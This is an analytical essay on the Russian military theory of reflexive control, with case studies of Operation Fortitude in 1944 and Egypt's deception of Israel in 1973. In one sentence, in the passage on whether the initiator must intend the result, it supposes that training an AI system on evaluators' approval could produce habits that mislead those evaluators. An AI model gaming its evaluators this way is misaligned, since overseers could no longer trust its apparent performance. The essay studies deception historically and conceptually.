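Thomas remarks that the first seven are essentially principles of deception. In the last two, the initiator also exploits the opponent's own sophistication. The attacker in the original example worked out a best response from a false table, and a less mathematical general might have been harder to predict. Reid's list is more useful than Komov's to somebody planning a deception or trying to detect one, because Reid names the premise that the initiator has to change, while Komov mostly names effects, such as exhaustion.

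### Degrees of reflex

Leonenko also counted layers of reasoning, which he called degrees of reflex. Side A has degree 0 if it acts without considering what side B will do. It has degree 1 if it models B's behaviour assuming that B ignores A. It has degree 2 if B has degree 1 and A allows for this, and so on. This count is close to Novikov and Chkhartishvili's, since it covers what the other side will do as well as what it knows.

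According to Leonenko, the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning. His definitions make this seem more plausible than it should, because they exclude a side that has misjudged its opponent's degree. A reaches degree 2 only if B really has degree 1. In practice, a commander cannot see the opponent's degree and may guess wrong, like the attacker who takes real guns for dummies.

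Leonenko thought that a side's degree of reflexion depends on its analytical ability, general education, experience and knowledge of the enemy. These are hard to quantify. In 2008 Major General V. D. Ryabchuk regretted that officers had still not worked out how to calculate the two sides' intellectual potential as they did other capabilities.

Leonenko thought computers both hinder and help reflexive control. They hinder it because they process data and compare options quickly, and so can expose a trick that a tired staff would miss. They help because they lack the intuition that might make a general distrust a report that seems too convenient. Leonenko concluded that officers now had to act against reconnaissance equipment and guidance systems as well as people, and that such systems "do not perceive to what a person reacts". In the simple case of the thermostat with a lamp beside it, the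 thermostat responds to the heat whatever its source, so the person with the lamp need not invent a plausible story.

His remark about intuition describes the computers of 1995. The more lasting point is that a machine also has a filter, consisting of its sensors and its designers' rules, and an initiator can study it as it would a general's.

### What standing the concept has now

Thomas's 2019 survey finds reflexive control discussed in about twenty areas of Russian writing, from deterrence and space operations to the defence of warships against aircraft. Almost all the texts are articles by individual officers and academics. They show that the idea is respectable and widely known, but articles in military journals do not bind commanders as doctrine does.

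The main official text in the survey is a 2011 Defence Ministry document on the activities of the armed forces in information space. Its definition of information war ends with forcing a state to make decisions in its opponents' interests. Thomas calls this a somewhat hidden reference to reflexive control, since the definition does not use the term. The match is loose, because a threat to bomb a capital could also force a decision, whereas Lefebvre's target decides voluntarily. The definition also applies to what other states might do to Russia, and Russian officers have often written about reflexive control as a danger. Major General N. I. Turko of the General Staff Academy, for example, feared its use by an opponent more than the direct use of armed force, and some Russians believe that the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s was a ploy to exhaust the Soviet economy.

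In 1997, Major General A. F. Klimenko wrote that reflexive control of the competing side is built into Russia's published military doctrine, because foreign governments read it and adjust their behaviour. This resembles Ionov's method of publishing a distorted doctrine. But every state that publishes a doctrine hopes to impress its rivals, so Klimenko's remark does not show that Russia followed Lefebvre's theory in writing its own.

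The term has become more established. In the 1970s Ionov could not have found it in a reference work, but a three-volume dictionary of military terms published in 2018 has several entries on reflexive control, with definitions dating from 2011 to 2014. One entry is for the "information packet", a technique for influencing the enemy, such as conveying a risk or forming a stereotype. These entries record how authors use the terms and are not instructions to the armed forces.

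In 2015 V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kiriushin proposed a special force, with its own staff and equipment, to study opponents and advise commanders on reflexive control. Two years later Chausov urged military colleges to train specialists in reflexive analysis, which means reconstructing the enemy's goals and reasoning. These proposals suggest that the armed forces did not yet have such units and courses, although secret ones might have existed. There was some technical research, however. In *Game-theoretical modeling of confrontation between the parties based on the reflexive control*, Vasiliev, Kazakov and Tarakanov of the air force academy in Voronezh built a mathematical model with an algorithm for finding the controlling side's best strategy, and applied it to assigning weapons to targets.

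De Kievit argues, partly from two speeches, that the Russian authorities still rely on the theory. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said that non-military measures should outnumber military ones by four to one. Colonel General Andrey Kartapolov showed slides in 2015 about dividing, deceiving and exhausting an adversary. De Kievit says only that the speeches hint at reflexive control. Kartapolov's methods resemble Komov's, but most armies try to divide and deceive their enemies, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he was using this theory.

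Russian officers have also disagreed about how well reflexive control works. Yüksel sorts them into modernists, who wanted to renew military theory and gave information a larger role, and traditionalists, who held to armed force and the older concepts and occupied most of the senior posts. In 2005, two advocates of reflexive control, A. V. Raskin and V. S. Pelyak, proposed identifying the main decision-makers in an enemy's command network and sending each the information on which he would base his decisions. V. I. Orlyansky replied in 2007 that such measures were really psychological operations, with limited uses for deception. A year later he judged that information had rather little effect on individuals and populations, and that it was too early to say reliable methods existed. Yüksel concludes that the High Command never agreed on what reflexive control meant or what it was for, and calls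 it an "essentially contested" concept. The label suits the period up to 2010, where Yüksel's thesis ends, but the thesis relies heavily on Orlyansky for the case against reflexive control.

More recent authors outside Russia disagree just as sharply. Klarić and Mandić (2024), in *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, a case study of Serbia, treat the concept as pivotal to Russian foreign policy. Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, a polemical article in Spanish, argues against such accounts that the concept is a modelling tool comparable to game theory, and that Western analysts have wrongly bundled it with "hybrid war". He adds that some Russian critics find it too abstract for practical use and regard any model of an enemy's intentions as partly guesswork. Vavríková (2026), in *Formovanie strategického rozhodovania bez použitia sily*, compares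 NATO and Russian doctrine more broadly, contrasting NATO's view of the information environment as a setting for operations with Russia's view of it as a tool. Russian doctrine could take this view without having drawn on Lefebvre's work.

Saíz Lasheras's best evidence is that reflexive control does not appear in the extensive Russian debate about hybrid war. The researchers Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela had noticed the same gap in 2020 and suggested that the debate might itself be a deception, meant to present hybrid war as a foreign invention. Saíz Lasheras thinks this far-fetched, and borrows an older argument that Moscow could not risk misleading its own officers just to mislead foreigners. The publication record supports him, because Chausov, Kazakov and others wrote openly about reflexive control in military journals during the same years, which suggests that Moscow was not trying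 to hide it.

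## What counts as reflexive control and what does not

Part of the disagreement over reflexive control comes from loose definitions. In *Algebra of Conflict*, Lefebvre and Smolyan define it as a transfer of grounds for decisions, but in the same passage they count provocation, intrigue, disguise and deceit in general as examples. The 2018 Russian dictionary of military terms, quoted by Thomas, has one entry in which the enemy makes a decision that the controlling side chose in advance, and another in which he merely makes "irrational decisions" and uses less of his combat capability. The techniques Chausov described in 2017 include jamming. Under definitions this broad, both a forged order and radio noise count as reflexive control.

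Four conditions give a stricter definition:

1. The initiator has a model of how the target gets from premises to decisions.
2. The initiator acts on those premises.
3. The target decides by its own procedure.
4. The target makes the decision the initiator aimed at, and makes it because of the changed premises.

The dummy guns on the weak northern flank meet all four, provided that the defender knew the attacker avoids strong positions.

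### Reasons and objections

Requiring the controller to have a model of the opponent's reasoning separates control from luck. If a work party leaves drainpipes on the northern ridge and enemy pilots mistake them for guns, the defender benefits but has not controlled the pilots. The best objection to this condition is that people can steer others without such a model, by trying things and repeating what works. The last part of this section argues that the condition should change to meet this objection.

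Reflexive control works through what the target believes or wants, so the initiator has to act on those premises. Most military acts change both the world and the enemy's beliefs, and whether an act meets this condition depends on which change produced the enemy's decision. When a defender shells a supply road, for example, the shells destroy lorries and also give the attacker a reason to guard the road. The shelling worked through the attacker's premises if the attacker sends a battalion to the road because it expects more shelling, but not if the attacker halts because it has no lorries left.

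The target's own procedure matters because Lefebvre's target decides voluntarily. A decision rule is itself a premise, so an initiator can try to change it, and whether the target still uses its own procedure depends on how the rule changes. A general who reads a leaked manual and adopts its advice because he finds it sound has used his own judgement. An intruder who rewrites the program of an air-defence computer has replaced its procedure, but one who feeds it false radar echoes has not. The target does not have to be clever. It only needs a rule that would have led to a different decision from different premises, so even a thermostat misled by a nearby lamp meets this condition.

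The last condition excludes unintended effects and decisions that the target would have made anyway, but it is very hard to check because nobody can rerun a war without the deception. *Russian reflexive control* (Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer, 2018), a report for Canada's defence research agency, warns that many activities look like reflexive control but are not, and that it is easy to overestimate how successful such campaigns are.

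A story that Thomas heard from a lieutenant in the Russian Interior Ministry shows the problem. In October 1993, opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building in Moscow, with a large crowd of supporters outside. The police let the crowd overrun one of their communication posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers discussed storming the building and one repeatedly ordered the other to get "the Chechen", meaning Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of parliament. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi appeared on the balcony and urged the crowd to capture the television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

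Thomas presents this as a success. But the plan was supposed to get the occupiers out of the building, and a man who fears an assault might keep his supporters close rather than send them across the city. The two leaders may also have wanted the television station anyway. The broadcast was an attempt at reflexive control because somebody chose it for its effect on the occupiers' reasoning. Whether it succeeded depends on what they would have done without it, and we can't tell that from the lieutenant's story.

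### Threats, bribes and jamming

Russian writers often include threats in reflexive control. Ionov listed ultimatums among his methods, and S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, whom Thomas cites, in 2012 called deterrence a "reflexive game" involving visions of victory and defeat. The word "voluntarily" does not exclude threats, because a general who stays behind a river when the enemy threatens to bomb his capital is weighing the likely losses, just like the general who avoids the dummy guns.

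The difference is in what the initiator changed. If it has the bombers and would use them, it has attached a real penalty to crossing the river, and the general's belief about that penalty is correct. A bribe likewise attaches a real reward. In a 2013 lecture on reflexive games, Chkhartishvili lists motivational and institutional control alongside informational control, which works by conveying information. Genuine threats and bribes are motivational, since they change what the target stands to gain or lose, while a law that forbids the crossing would be institutional.

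If the initiator has no bombers, or would never send them, it has changed only the general's beliefs, and the bluff is reflexive control. Many deterrents combine a real threat with a bluff. The Soviet Union had real missiles, but Thomas describes how its military also paraded fake intercontinental ones with huge warheads, knowing that foreign attachés would report them in detail, and prepared further false evidence for Western intelligence services to find. According to Thomas, the planners also hoped that foreign scientists would waste time and money trying to copy the technology. They were trying to induce a specific decision, though Thomas names no laboratory that made it.

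Jamming normally fails two of the conditions for reflexive control. It deprives the enemy of information instead of giving him a premise to decide from, and the jammer usually has no particular decision in mind. But jamming can count if a commander has standing orders to withdraw when he loses contact with headquarters. A jammer who knows this can cut contact to make him withdraw, because the commander uses the loss of contact as a premise for his decision.

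A computer virus can combine steering with sabotage. In 2012, supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails that promised instructions for a rally against Putin. The attached document installed software that overwrote their files. Thomas counts such emails as a type of reflexive control. The term fits only the decision to open the document, which the recipients made for their own reasons, because the software would then have destroyed the files whatever they thought or decided next.

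### Concealment, lies and honest persuasion

A defender that covers its tanks with netting to keep aircraft from bombing them is using plain concealment, since it wants the enemy to be unaware of them. If it hides only the tanks in the south so that the attacker will think the south is empty and strike there, the netting becomes a means of reflexive control.

Lies, too, count as reflexive control only when they are meant to produce a particular decision. *Russian Information Warfare* (2018), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, places reflexive control one step beyond disinformation, because the initiator predetermines the adversary's response as well as deceiving him. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) describes an imagined crisis in which one side, Red, spends weeks or months eroding trust in the institutions of a country called Norland. This could do great damage and make later manipulation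 easier, but it is not reflexive control, because it aims at a general loss of trust rather than a particular decision.

The American term "perception management" is wider still. The US Department of Defense uses it for conveying or withholding information to influence foreign audiences, leaders and intelligence systems, and ultimately to produce behaviour that favours the originator. It covers true messages, secrecy, deception and psychological operations. Thomas regards the two ideas as close, but says that reflexive control aims more to control a subject than to manage it. Reflexive control also requires a particular decision to influence and knowledge of how the opponent reasons, whereas an official can manage perceptions without either, simply by improving his country's reputation abroad.

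A true premise can still mislead, and using one this way can meet all four conditions. For example, suppose the defender lets the attacker learn from a captured courier's papers that twenty guns reached the northern flank on Monday. The papers are accurate, but they leave out that the guns will move on before the attack. The attacker can verify every word and still reach the conclusion the defender wants.

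Honest persuasion is harder to exclude. An engineer who tells a driver that the bridge ahead is down, hoping the driver will take another road, also has a model of the driver and acts on a premise, and the driver then freely does what the engineer wanted. The difference is how the engineer chose what to say. If the bridge had been sound, an honest engineer would have said so, even if she still preferred the driver to take the other road. An initiator chooses premises for the decision they will produce, so in the same circumstances it would have lied, kept quiet or found some other argument. The fourth condition should therefore require that the initiator chose the premise for its effect on the decision. A single true message may not reveal which kind of sender it came from, because an observer also has to know what the sender says when the truth doesn't favor the decision the sender wants.

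On this reading, an initiator can succeed even when the target recognizes the attempt to influence it. For example, an enemy might send a besieged commander a photograph of his relief column turning back. The commander knows that the enemy wants him to surrender and would have sent nothing if the column were advancing. He verifies that the photograph is genuine and surrenders because he has no better choice. Lefebvre and Smolyan thought that an initiator gains most when it hides its influence, but their definition does not require concealment. Economists study a related case, called Bayesian persuasion, in which the receiver knows how the sender selects information.

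Ionov's method of leaving an encircled enemy a way out resembles reflexive control but is not an example of it, because the besieger changes the enemy commander's real options by opening a road. It becomes reflexive control if the road is already open and the besieger arranges for the commander to find out about it, or if the road only appears to be open.

### Steering and degrading

Flooding an enemy with messages can be reflexive control or a form of jamming. *Cognitive Warfare* separates several aims Red might have during the first 72 hours of its crisis. Red may want to saturate its opponents with information so that they cannot agree on what is happening, or to make their decisions slower and more error-prone. It may also want them to make a particular mistake, such as moving a convoy late.

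If a flood of messages is more than the staff can read, it degrades their procedure. But some commanders have a rule that a convoy may not leave until all the reports on its route agree. An initiator who knows this rule can delay the convoy by sending a few contradictory reports, while the staff follow their procedure correctly. The number of messages therefore does not determine whether an action counts as reflexive control. In this case, a few well-chosen reports would work better than a flood.

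Tarasenko treats degrading as a fallback. In his procedure, the initiator first looks for influences that will make the subject choose the alternative the initiator wants. If there are none, and any other choice would be unwelcome, Tarasenko considers it justified to put the subject into a state of frustration, in which it cannot choose at all. This order makes sense for an initiator, but frustration does not meet the fourth condition.

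Komov's eleven methods can be divided in the same way. Thomas describes each only briefly, so the table classifies them by the effect he describes.

| Komov's method | Decision it names | Reflexive control? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Move forces to a threatened region | Yes, if the threat is false or selectively shown |
| Provocation | Take an action that helps the initiator | Yes, once the initiator has chosen the action |
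| Exhaustion | Carry out useless operations | Yes, if the enemy expects them to be useful |
| Division | Act against the coalition's interests | Yes, once the initiator has chosen the act |
| Pacification | Stay at a low level of alert | Yes |
| Deterrence | Do not attack | Only so far as the superiority is bluff or selectively shown |
| Distraction | Reconsider the direction of attack | Partly, since the enemy may reconsider and carry on |
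| Paralysis | Do nothing | Only if the enemy chooses to wait |
| Overload | None | No, it degrades decision-making |
| Suggestion | None | No, it changes attitudes |
| Pressure | None | No, it weakens a government's standing |

Pacification is a clear example because the decision it seeks from the opponent is so ordinary. De Kievit (2023), in *Reflexive Control in the Russo-Ukraine War*, describes preparing for combat under the guise of an exercise as a classic technique, and illustrates it with Russia's Zapad-2021 manoeuvres. The side watching the exercise has a reasonable rule against mobilising every time a neighbour trains its troops.

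The three methods at the bottom of the table can still help an initiator by preparing the target for reflexive control. A confused staff checks information less carefully, and a distrusted government may find it harder to correct a false report.

### Whether the initiator must intend the result

Reid's list of kinds of reflexive control includes transferring a picture of one's own goal, and Thomas gives the basketball feint as a classic example. The attacker rises as if to shoot, the defender jumps to block, and the attacker goes round him. Neither has time to reason in words, but the defender follows a rule, to jump when the shooter rises, and the attacker exploits it. The attacker's model of the defender is a trained habit that he might be unable to describe.

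Suppose the factory manager who prepares for the inspector's visits never thinks about how she reasons. He has only noticed that inspections go better when the loud machines are off and the floor is freshly painted, so he turns off the machines and paints the floor before each visit. The inspector takes the quiet and the paint as signs of good maintenance and passes the factory. Her premises and her mistake are the same whether or not the manager has a theory of her, so it would be odd to say that she was steered only if he had one. Training that rewards an AI system for its evaluators' approval could produce similar habits, whether or not the system plans them.

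Some moths have large eye-like spots on their wings. When a bird approaches, the moth opens its wings, and the bird may hesitate or fly off. The spots change the information the bird acts on, and the bird, following its own rule, leaves because of them. The moth does not plan or understand this. It has the spots because birds ate fewer of its ancestors that had them. Biologists disagree about whether birds mistake the spots for a predator's eyes or are only startled by a bold pattern. If they are only startled, the spots are more like Komov's overload than a false picture.

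Lefebvre would probably have excluded the moth, because by reflexion he meant modelling oneself and others, and his 1984 definition refers to a decision chosen beforehand. Even if intention is not required, an accident that happens to benefit somebody does not count unless the premise is there because of its effect on the target. The drainpipes on the ridge do not count, because nobody left them there to deter attackers and no process kept them there for that reason. They would become a means of control if the defender noticed that the enemy was staying away and ordered them to be left in place.

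In reflexive control, then, the initiator must act on the target's premises, leave the target to decide by its own procedure, and get the wanted decision because the premises changed. The initiator does not need an explicit model, but somebody must have chosen the premise, or learning or natural selection must have preserved it, because of the decision it produces. "Aimed at" therefore covers both results that somebody intended and results that a process selected for.

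Intention still affects what an initiator can do. The moth can exploit only responses that birds showed in the past, and its pattern changes over generations. The manager needs a few inspections to learn what works. A commander with a good model of his opponent can succeed with a trick that nobody has tried before.

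## Operation Fortitude, 1944

Operation Fortitude was the deception that covered the Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944. Before the landings, its planners wanted German commanders to expect the main attack in the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England. After the landings, the planners wanted them to regard Normandy as a diversion and keep waiting for the main attack. British officers did most of the planning, using methods they had developed earlier in the war. They had no theory of reflexive control, since Lefebvre's work came two decades later.

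Some of Fortitude's methods came from Dudley Clarke, who ran British deception in the Middle East. According to the Washington Times (2012), his first rule was to feed an adversary information to make him do something, not just think something. A commander who believes in a false threat may stand and face it or retreat. Italian troops once retreated from an attack that Clarke had invented and ended up facing the real one.

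In Fortitude, the Allies wanted the Germans to decide to keep their Fifteenth Army where it was. That army held the Channel coast north-east of the landing beaches, including the Pas-de-Calais, and had three panzer divisions in its area. The Allies shaped the premises of that decision by influencing what the Germans believed about how many divisions were still in England, where they were and what they were waiting to do.

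### What the Germans already believed

The Pas-de-Calais was an obvious place to attack, and German commanders had concentrated on it before Fortitude began. *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1951), a history by the Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section compiled largely from captured German records, reproduces an October 1943 report by the German commander-in-chief in the West, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt. The Fifteenth Army, whose sector included the Pas-de-Calais, then had nine divisions on 720 kilometres of coast, while the Seventh Army, which held Normandy and Brittany, had eight on 1,700 kilometres. The Allies started planning Fortitude two months later.

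General Hans von Salmuth, who commanded the Fifteenth Army, expected an attack there for a reason that British agents had not given him. The Germans were preparing sites in his area for long-range weapons. In a letter that same October, he told Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations at the armed forces high command, that these weapons would force the British to land among them.

English Heritage's *D-Day Deception* describes the aim as reinforcing a belief that the German high command already held. Reinforcing a belief is easier than planting a new one, because the target already has its own reasons for holding it. Egypt's planners took the same approach with Israel in 1973.

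German opinion was divided. In the spring of 1944 Hitler thought Normandy and Brittany the most threatened sectors, and in May Jodl demanded reinforcements on his behalf for the Cotentin peninsula in western Normandy. On 29 May Rundstedt's headquarters noted that the bombing of the Seine bridges might point to Normandy. A week later it still thought the most likely target lay between the mouth of the Scheldt and Normandy, and saw no immediate prospect of invasion. *A Bodyguard of Lies*, on the Liberation Trilogy website, therefore concludes that Fortitude never fully convinced the high command that the attack would come in the Pas-de-Calais.

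### The invented army group

The Allies needed a force that could plausibly attack Calais, so they built up the First United States Army Group in south-east England out of real and imaginary units. They put George Patton in command. The Germans considered him the most daring Allied general, and he was available because he had disgraced himself by slapping two shell-shocked soldiers.

False radio traffic helped make this force appear to be in the south-east. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), a study from the US Air Force's staff college, reports that a small team began transmitting on 24 April and imitated the messages of more than 150,000 men. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, signallers recorded real exercises on magnetic wire and wrote scripts for later transmissions. When a real unit left for its port of embarkation, it kept radio silence while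 a few operators stayed behind to send its usual messages. The British believed that German listeners could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours. That skill helped the deceivers, because a worse listening service might have missed the false signals.

Dummy landing craft lay in the estuaries, with lights around them at night, but German aircraft seldom got through to see them. Allied bombing was much easier to notice. On 5 June Army Group B, which commanded both the Fifteenth and the Seventh Armies, reported that the concentration of air attacks between Dunkirk and Dieppe and on the Seine and Oise bridges "confirms the previously assumed focal point of the major landing". Bombing the bridges also helped the actual landing, since German troops would need them to reach Normandy.

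The most detailed false information came from double agents. By August 1940 MI5, the British security service, controlled every German agent in Britain. The Germans had made this easier by telling new agents to contact existing ones, who were already working for the British. The Twenty Committee decided what the agents could report. In late April 1944, one agent reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, when one was still in Wales and the other in Wiltshire. A few days later a second agent, known as Brutus, reported the same move. Brutus was a Polish officer who the Germans believed was working inside Patton's headquarters.

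German intelligence treated a second agent's report as independent confirmation of the first. Because the British controlled both agents, this habit was the weak link in the German filter, to use Leonenko's term.

Tavares gives German estimates of the number of Allied divisions in Britain:

| Date | German estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 55 | 37 |
| May 1944 | 79 | 52 |

On 5 June, the German army's intelligence section for the West counted about 75 large formations, some 60 of them in the south of England. Tavares also cites an estimate of 90 divisions, when 44 were actually available for the invasion. The figure of 90 comes from David Irving. A British judge found in 2000 that Irving had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence, so it is safer not to rely on his figure.

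In both January and May, the German estimate was about 50 percent too high, so Fortitude kept an existing exaggeration growing in proportion to the real army. Earlier British deceptions had probably contributed to that exaggeration. In late 1943, 11 of the 34 divisions that German intelligence placed in southern England were imaginary.

About eight divisions landed on the first day. A German officer who believed the Allies had started with 75 in Britain would conclude that 67 remained. The true number remaining was about 44, which was still large, so the count alone did not make a second landing believable. The officer also had to believe that many of those divisions were waiting opposite Calais under Patton rather than waiting for ships to Normandy. As the real divisions crossed, the imaginary ones made up a growing share of the remaining threat.

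### Garbo's message

The most important agent was Juan Pujol, a Catalan whom the British called Garbo. He offered to spy on Britain for the Germans but intended to work for the British, who turned him away several times. From Lisbon, he spent nine months writing reports about an England he had never seen, using a map, a guidebook and two reference books. British codebreakers then learned from German messages that submarines were preparing to attack a Malta convoy he had made up. MI5 brought him to London, where he built up a network of 27 imaginary sub-agents. If one of his reports proved false, he could blame a sub-agent, whom MI5 could then pretend to arrest.

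In the early hours of 6 June, Garbo warned the Germans that the invasion had begun. The Allied supreme commander had approved the warning because it would arrive too late to help them. County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024) recounts that Garbo's handlers in Madrid were not listening, and Tavares says they passed the message on only at 6.08. The delay did Garbo no harm, since he could show that he had tried, and the true warning made his next important message more credible.

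Garbo sent that message around midnight on 8–9 June (just before midnight according to Tavares, just after in other accounts). He wrote that he had consulted his agents and considered the landings "a diversionary maneuver designed to draw off enemy reserves". He pointed to the strong forces in the south-east and east of England and said the next attack would probably come in the Pas-de-Calais. Hitler had a copy by 10 p.m. on 9 June. By 7:30 the next morning he had cancelled orders sending reserves to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division.

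In Lefebvre's notation, X can stand for the Allies and Y for the Germans. The imaginary divisions belong to Ty, the German picture of the situation, and the supposed Allied plan for Calais belongs to Txy, the German picture of how the Allies saw the situation. Garbo's message also supplied a longer term, Tyxy, by telling the Germans that the Allies expected them to mistake Normandy for the main attack. A German officer who accepted this thought he had seen through an Allied trick and could defeat it by leaving his reserves near Calais.

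That officer was reasoning at rank 2, so the British had to plan at rank 3 to exploit his reasoning. His extra layer of reflexion made him easier to steer, because a less suspicious commander might have sent the reserves to the fighting.

### Reading the enemy's reaction

The Germans encrypted many of their radio messages with the Enigma machine, whose cipher they thought was unbreakable. The British could read these messages, often as quickly as their intended recipients. They called the resulting intelligence Ultra, and Tavares argues that it turned Fortitude into a "closed loop".

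In a loop of this kind, the British planners were the controller and German beliefs were the controlled process. False reports and radio traffic were the commands, and decrypted messages were the feedback. The planners might send a report through Garbo, then read the decrypted messages about it from Madrid to Berlin. If the Germans believed the report, other agents could add details. If they doubted it, Garbo could blame a sub-agent to protect his reputation. In the northern part of the operation, which threatened Norway, the British learned from decrypts that the Germans believed a full British army was in Scotland with an American corps attached. The agents then reported units that fitted this belief.

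The Germans unintentionally provided more feedback by sending their agents questionnaires. A question about the Dover area showed that they were interested in it, and the way they asked might also show what they already knew.

A defender who relies on a one-off lie, like the one with the dummy guns, may learn only when the attack begins that the attacker has recognised them as fake. An initiator with a return channel can discover the failure earlier and change the story or stop relying on it. The planners of Fortitude needed a return channel because their deception had to last for weeks, while the Germans kept receiving new information from the battlefield.

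The Germans also checked their picture of England by questioning their agents, comparing the answers and correcting their maps. But the British were writing many of those answers, so much of the information the Germans relied on to find errors came from the people trying to mislead them.

Ultra gave the Allies an incomplete picture because it covered only radio messages, and German commanders did much of their business by telephone on D-Day. A decrypt could also show that an intelligence officer believed Garbo without showing what Hitler would do. According to Google Arts & Culture, a deciphered message of Garbo's from after the landings let the Allies know that the high command had accepted the deception. The message is good evidence of belief, but the planners also had to see where the German divisions went. If the Germans had discovered that the British were reading Enigma, they could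 also have used it to deceive the British.

### Did Fortitude change the German decision?

The second part of *The Campaign in North-West Europe*, completed by the Army Headquarters Historical Section in 1952, uses German records to show that the Germans feared a second landing until late July. Around the middle of June, they would not weaken the Fifteenth Army because they expected another landing. Rommel, who commanded Army Group B, was still apprehensive on 19 June, and so was his headquarters on 10 July. By 21 July the Germans thought a second landing less probable. On 27 July, 51 days after D-Day, they no longer expected one, and the Fifteenth Army's infantry began moving to Normandy. According to Tavares, the Germans held back seven divisions that could have attacked the Allies in Normandy, although four armoured or motorised divisions did go there.

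The accounts that give Fortitude most credit for this rely heavily on people who took part. Hesketh helped run the operation he described in *Fortitude*, which he wrote as an internal government report at the end of the war, according to Publishers Weekly. Tavares takes the figure of seven divisions from Tomás Harris, Garbo's case officer. Both Hesketh and Harris knew the files well, but they were assessing their own work.

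Michael Howard, who wrote the official history of British strategic deception, had less reason to exaggerate. Tavares cites his view that the German high command's picture of the invasion armies was "almost entirely" the work of Garbo, Brutus and their associates. The imaginary units are strong evidence for this, because the Germans could not have observed divisions that did not exist. But Howard's claim is about what the Germans believed, and they might have kept the Fifteenth Army at Calais even without those beliefs.

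Barbier (2007) argues that historians persistently exaggerate Fortitude's effect on German operations and so neglect other military reasons for the German failure. A summary in WorldCat's entry for *D-Day Deception* (2009), a later edition of her book, adds that the Allies could have succeeded without the deception. Bickell (2000), in *War & Society*, is also sceptical. The sceptics give more weight to existing German beliefs, Allied air power and disputes within the German command. But the older view is still popular, and the Kirkus review of Taylor Downing's *The Army That Never Was* (2024) credits Fortitude with a "pivotal role" in the landings.

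Air attacks would have slowed the Fifteenth Army's divisions even if Hitler had sent them to Normandy at once. The Germans lost 500 locomotives between 20 and 28 May, and damage to the Seine bridges had cut the army's direct route. But slow transport does not explain why he waited seven weeks to send the infantry.

Disputes over command help explain the German response on the first day. Rommel wanted control of the panzer divisions to use them near the beaches, while Rundstedt wanted to keep them back for a counter-attack. Hitler reserved some of them for the high command. Early on 6 June, Rundstedt's chief of staff asked to use these reserves, and Jodl refused. One of Jodl's officers later said that Jodl did not think the evidence showed that the main landing had begun. Fortitude may have added to his doubt, but the early reports were so confused that a cautious officer might have hesitated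 anyway.

A deception causes a decision if the target would have decided differently without it; otherwise it only confirms the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the seven divisions near Calais loses the Germans 1 unit if no second landing comes, and that sending them away loses 3 units if one does. If p is the probability of a second landing, the expected loss is 1 − p from keeping them there and 3p from sending them away, so keeping them is better whenever p is above 1/4. A commander who already puts p at 60 per cent will keep them there with or without Garbo. If the fighting in Normandy has lowered his estimate to 15 per cent and Garbo raises it to 30, Garbo has changed the decision.

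The evidence from before D-Day mostly suggests that Fortitude confirmed what the Germans already believed. The Fifteenth Army had far more troops per kilometre of coast than the Seventh before anyone planned Fortitude, and Army Group B said the bombing confirmed what it had already assumed. Norway is another reason not to give the deception too much credit. The German army's radio interceptors there had moved to Finland to work against the Russians, so they were not receiving the false traffic from Scotland. The garrison stayed anyway, and Jodl said after the war that Hitler had always feared an attack on Norway. Fortitude may still have had some effect, since double agents were also reporting a threat to Norway, but troops staying where they were is weak evidence that a deception worked.

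In January Jodl recommended throwing everything against the first landing, whatever the risk elsewhere, and Hitler broadly agreed. A German general later attributed Hitler's change of mind that spring largely to Rommel's influence, not to British deception. The case that deception changed Hitler's decisions is stronger after D-Day. On 10 June, less than twelve hours after receiving Garbo's message, Hitler reversed an order that was already in effect. The 1st SS Panzer Division did not reach the Paris area until about 25 June.

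Even this reversal had more than one possible cause. A German agent in Stockholm, whom the British did not control, had independently concluded that Normandy was a diversion, and another had reported that attacks on Norway and Denmark would follow within days. Hitler might have stopped the division because of those reports alone. Garbo's message probably contributed, since it came from the agent the Germans trusted most and gave a specific reason to keep the reserves near Calais. The case for crediting Fortitude with the whole seven-week delay is weaker, but the imaginary divisions gave the Germans a reason to keep fearing a second landing after most of the real divisions had crossed.

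## Egypt's deception of Israel before the 1973 war

In 1973 Egypt wanted Israel to keep dismissing the threat of a real attack, unlike the planners of Fortitude, who wanted the Germans to keep expecting one that would never come. On 6 October, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai while Syria attacked the Golan Heights. Israel had captured both territories in 1967.

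Egypt hoped above all to delay Israel's mobilisation, because reservists made up most of the Israeli army. According to Tovy's *From Maneuvers to War*, a study of the Egyptian plan, Israel's generals counted on 24 to 48 hours' warning to call them up. If the call came late, a thin line of regular troops would have to hold the canal alone.

### The Concept

Israeli military intelligence had a theory of when its neighbours would fight, which became known as "the Concept". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise attack, summarised it as two assumptions: Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, above all at the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to have the necessary weapons before 1975 or 1976, so it expected no major war in 1973.

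The theory was reasonable when Israel adopted it. Israeli aircraft had hit targets deep inside Egypt during the War of Attrition, which ended in 1970, and Egypt could not respond in kind. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, adds that Israel had good evidence that Egypt's general staff in 1971 and 1972 thought even a limited ground attack could end in disaster without adequate defence against aircraft.

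Some of this evidence came from Ashraf Marwan, a close aide to Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and a spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The history *Israel's Wars, 1947–1993* treats the documents he passed on as the foundation of the Concept. If so, the Concept began as an accurate report of Egyptian thinking.

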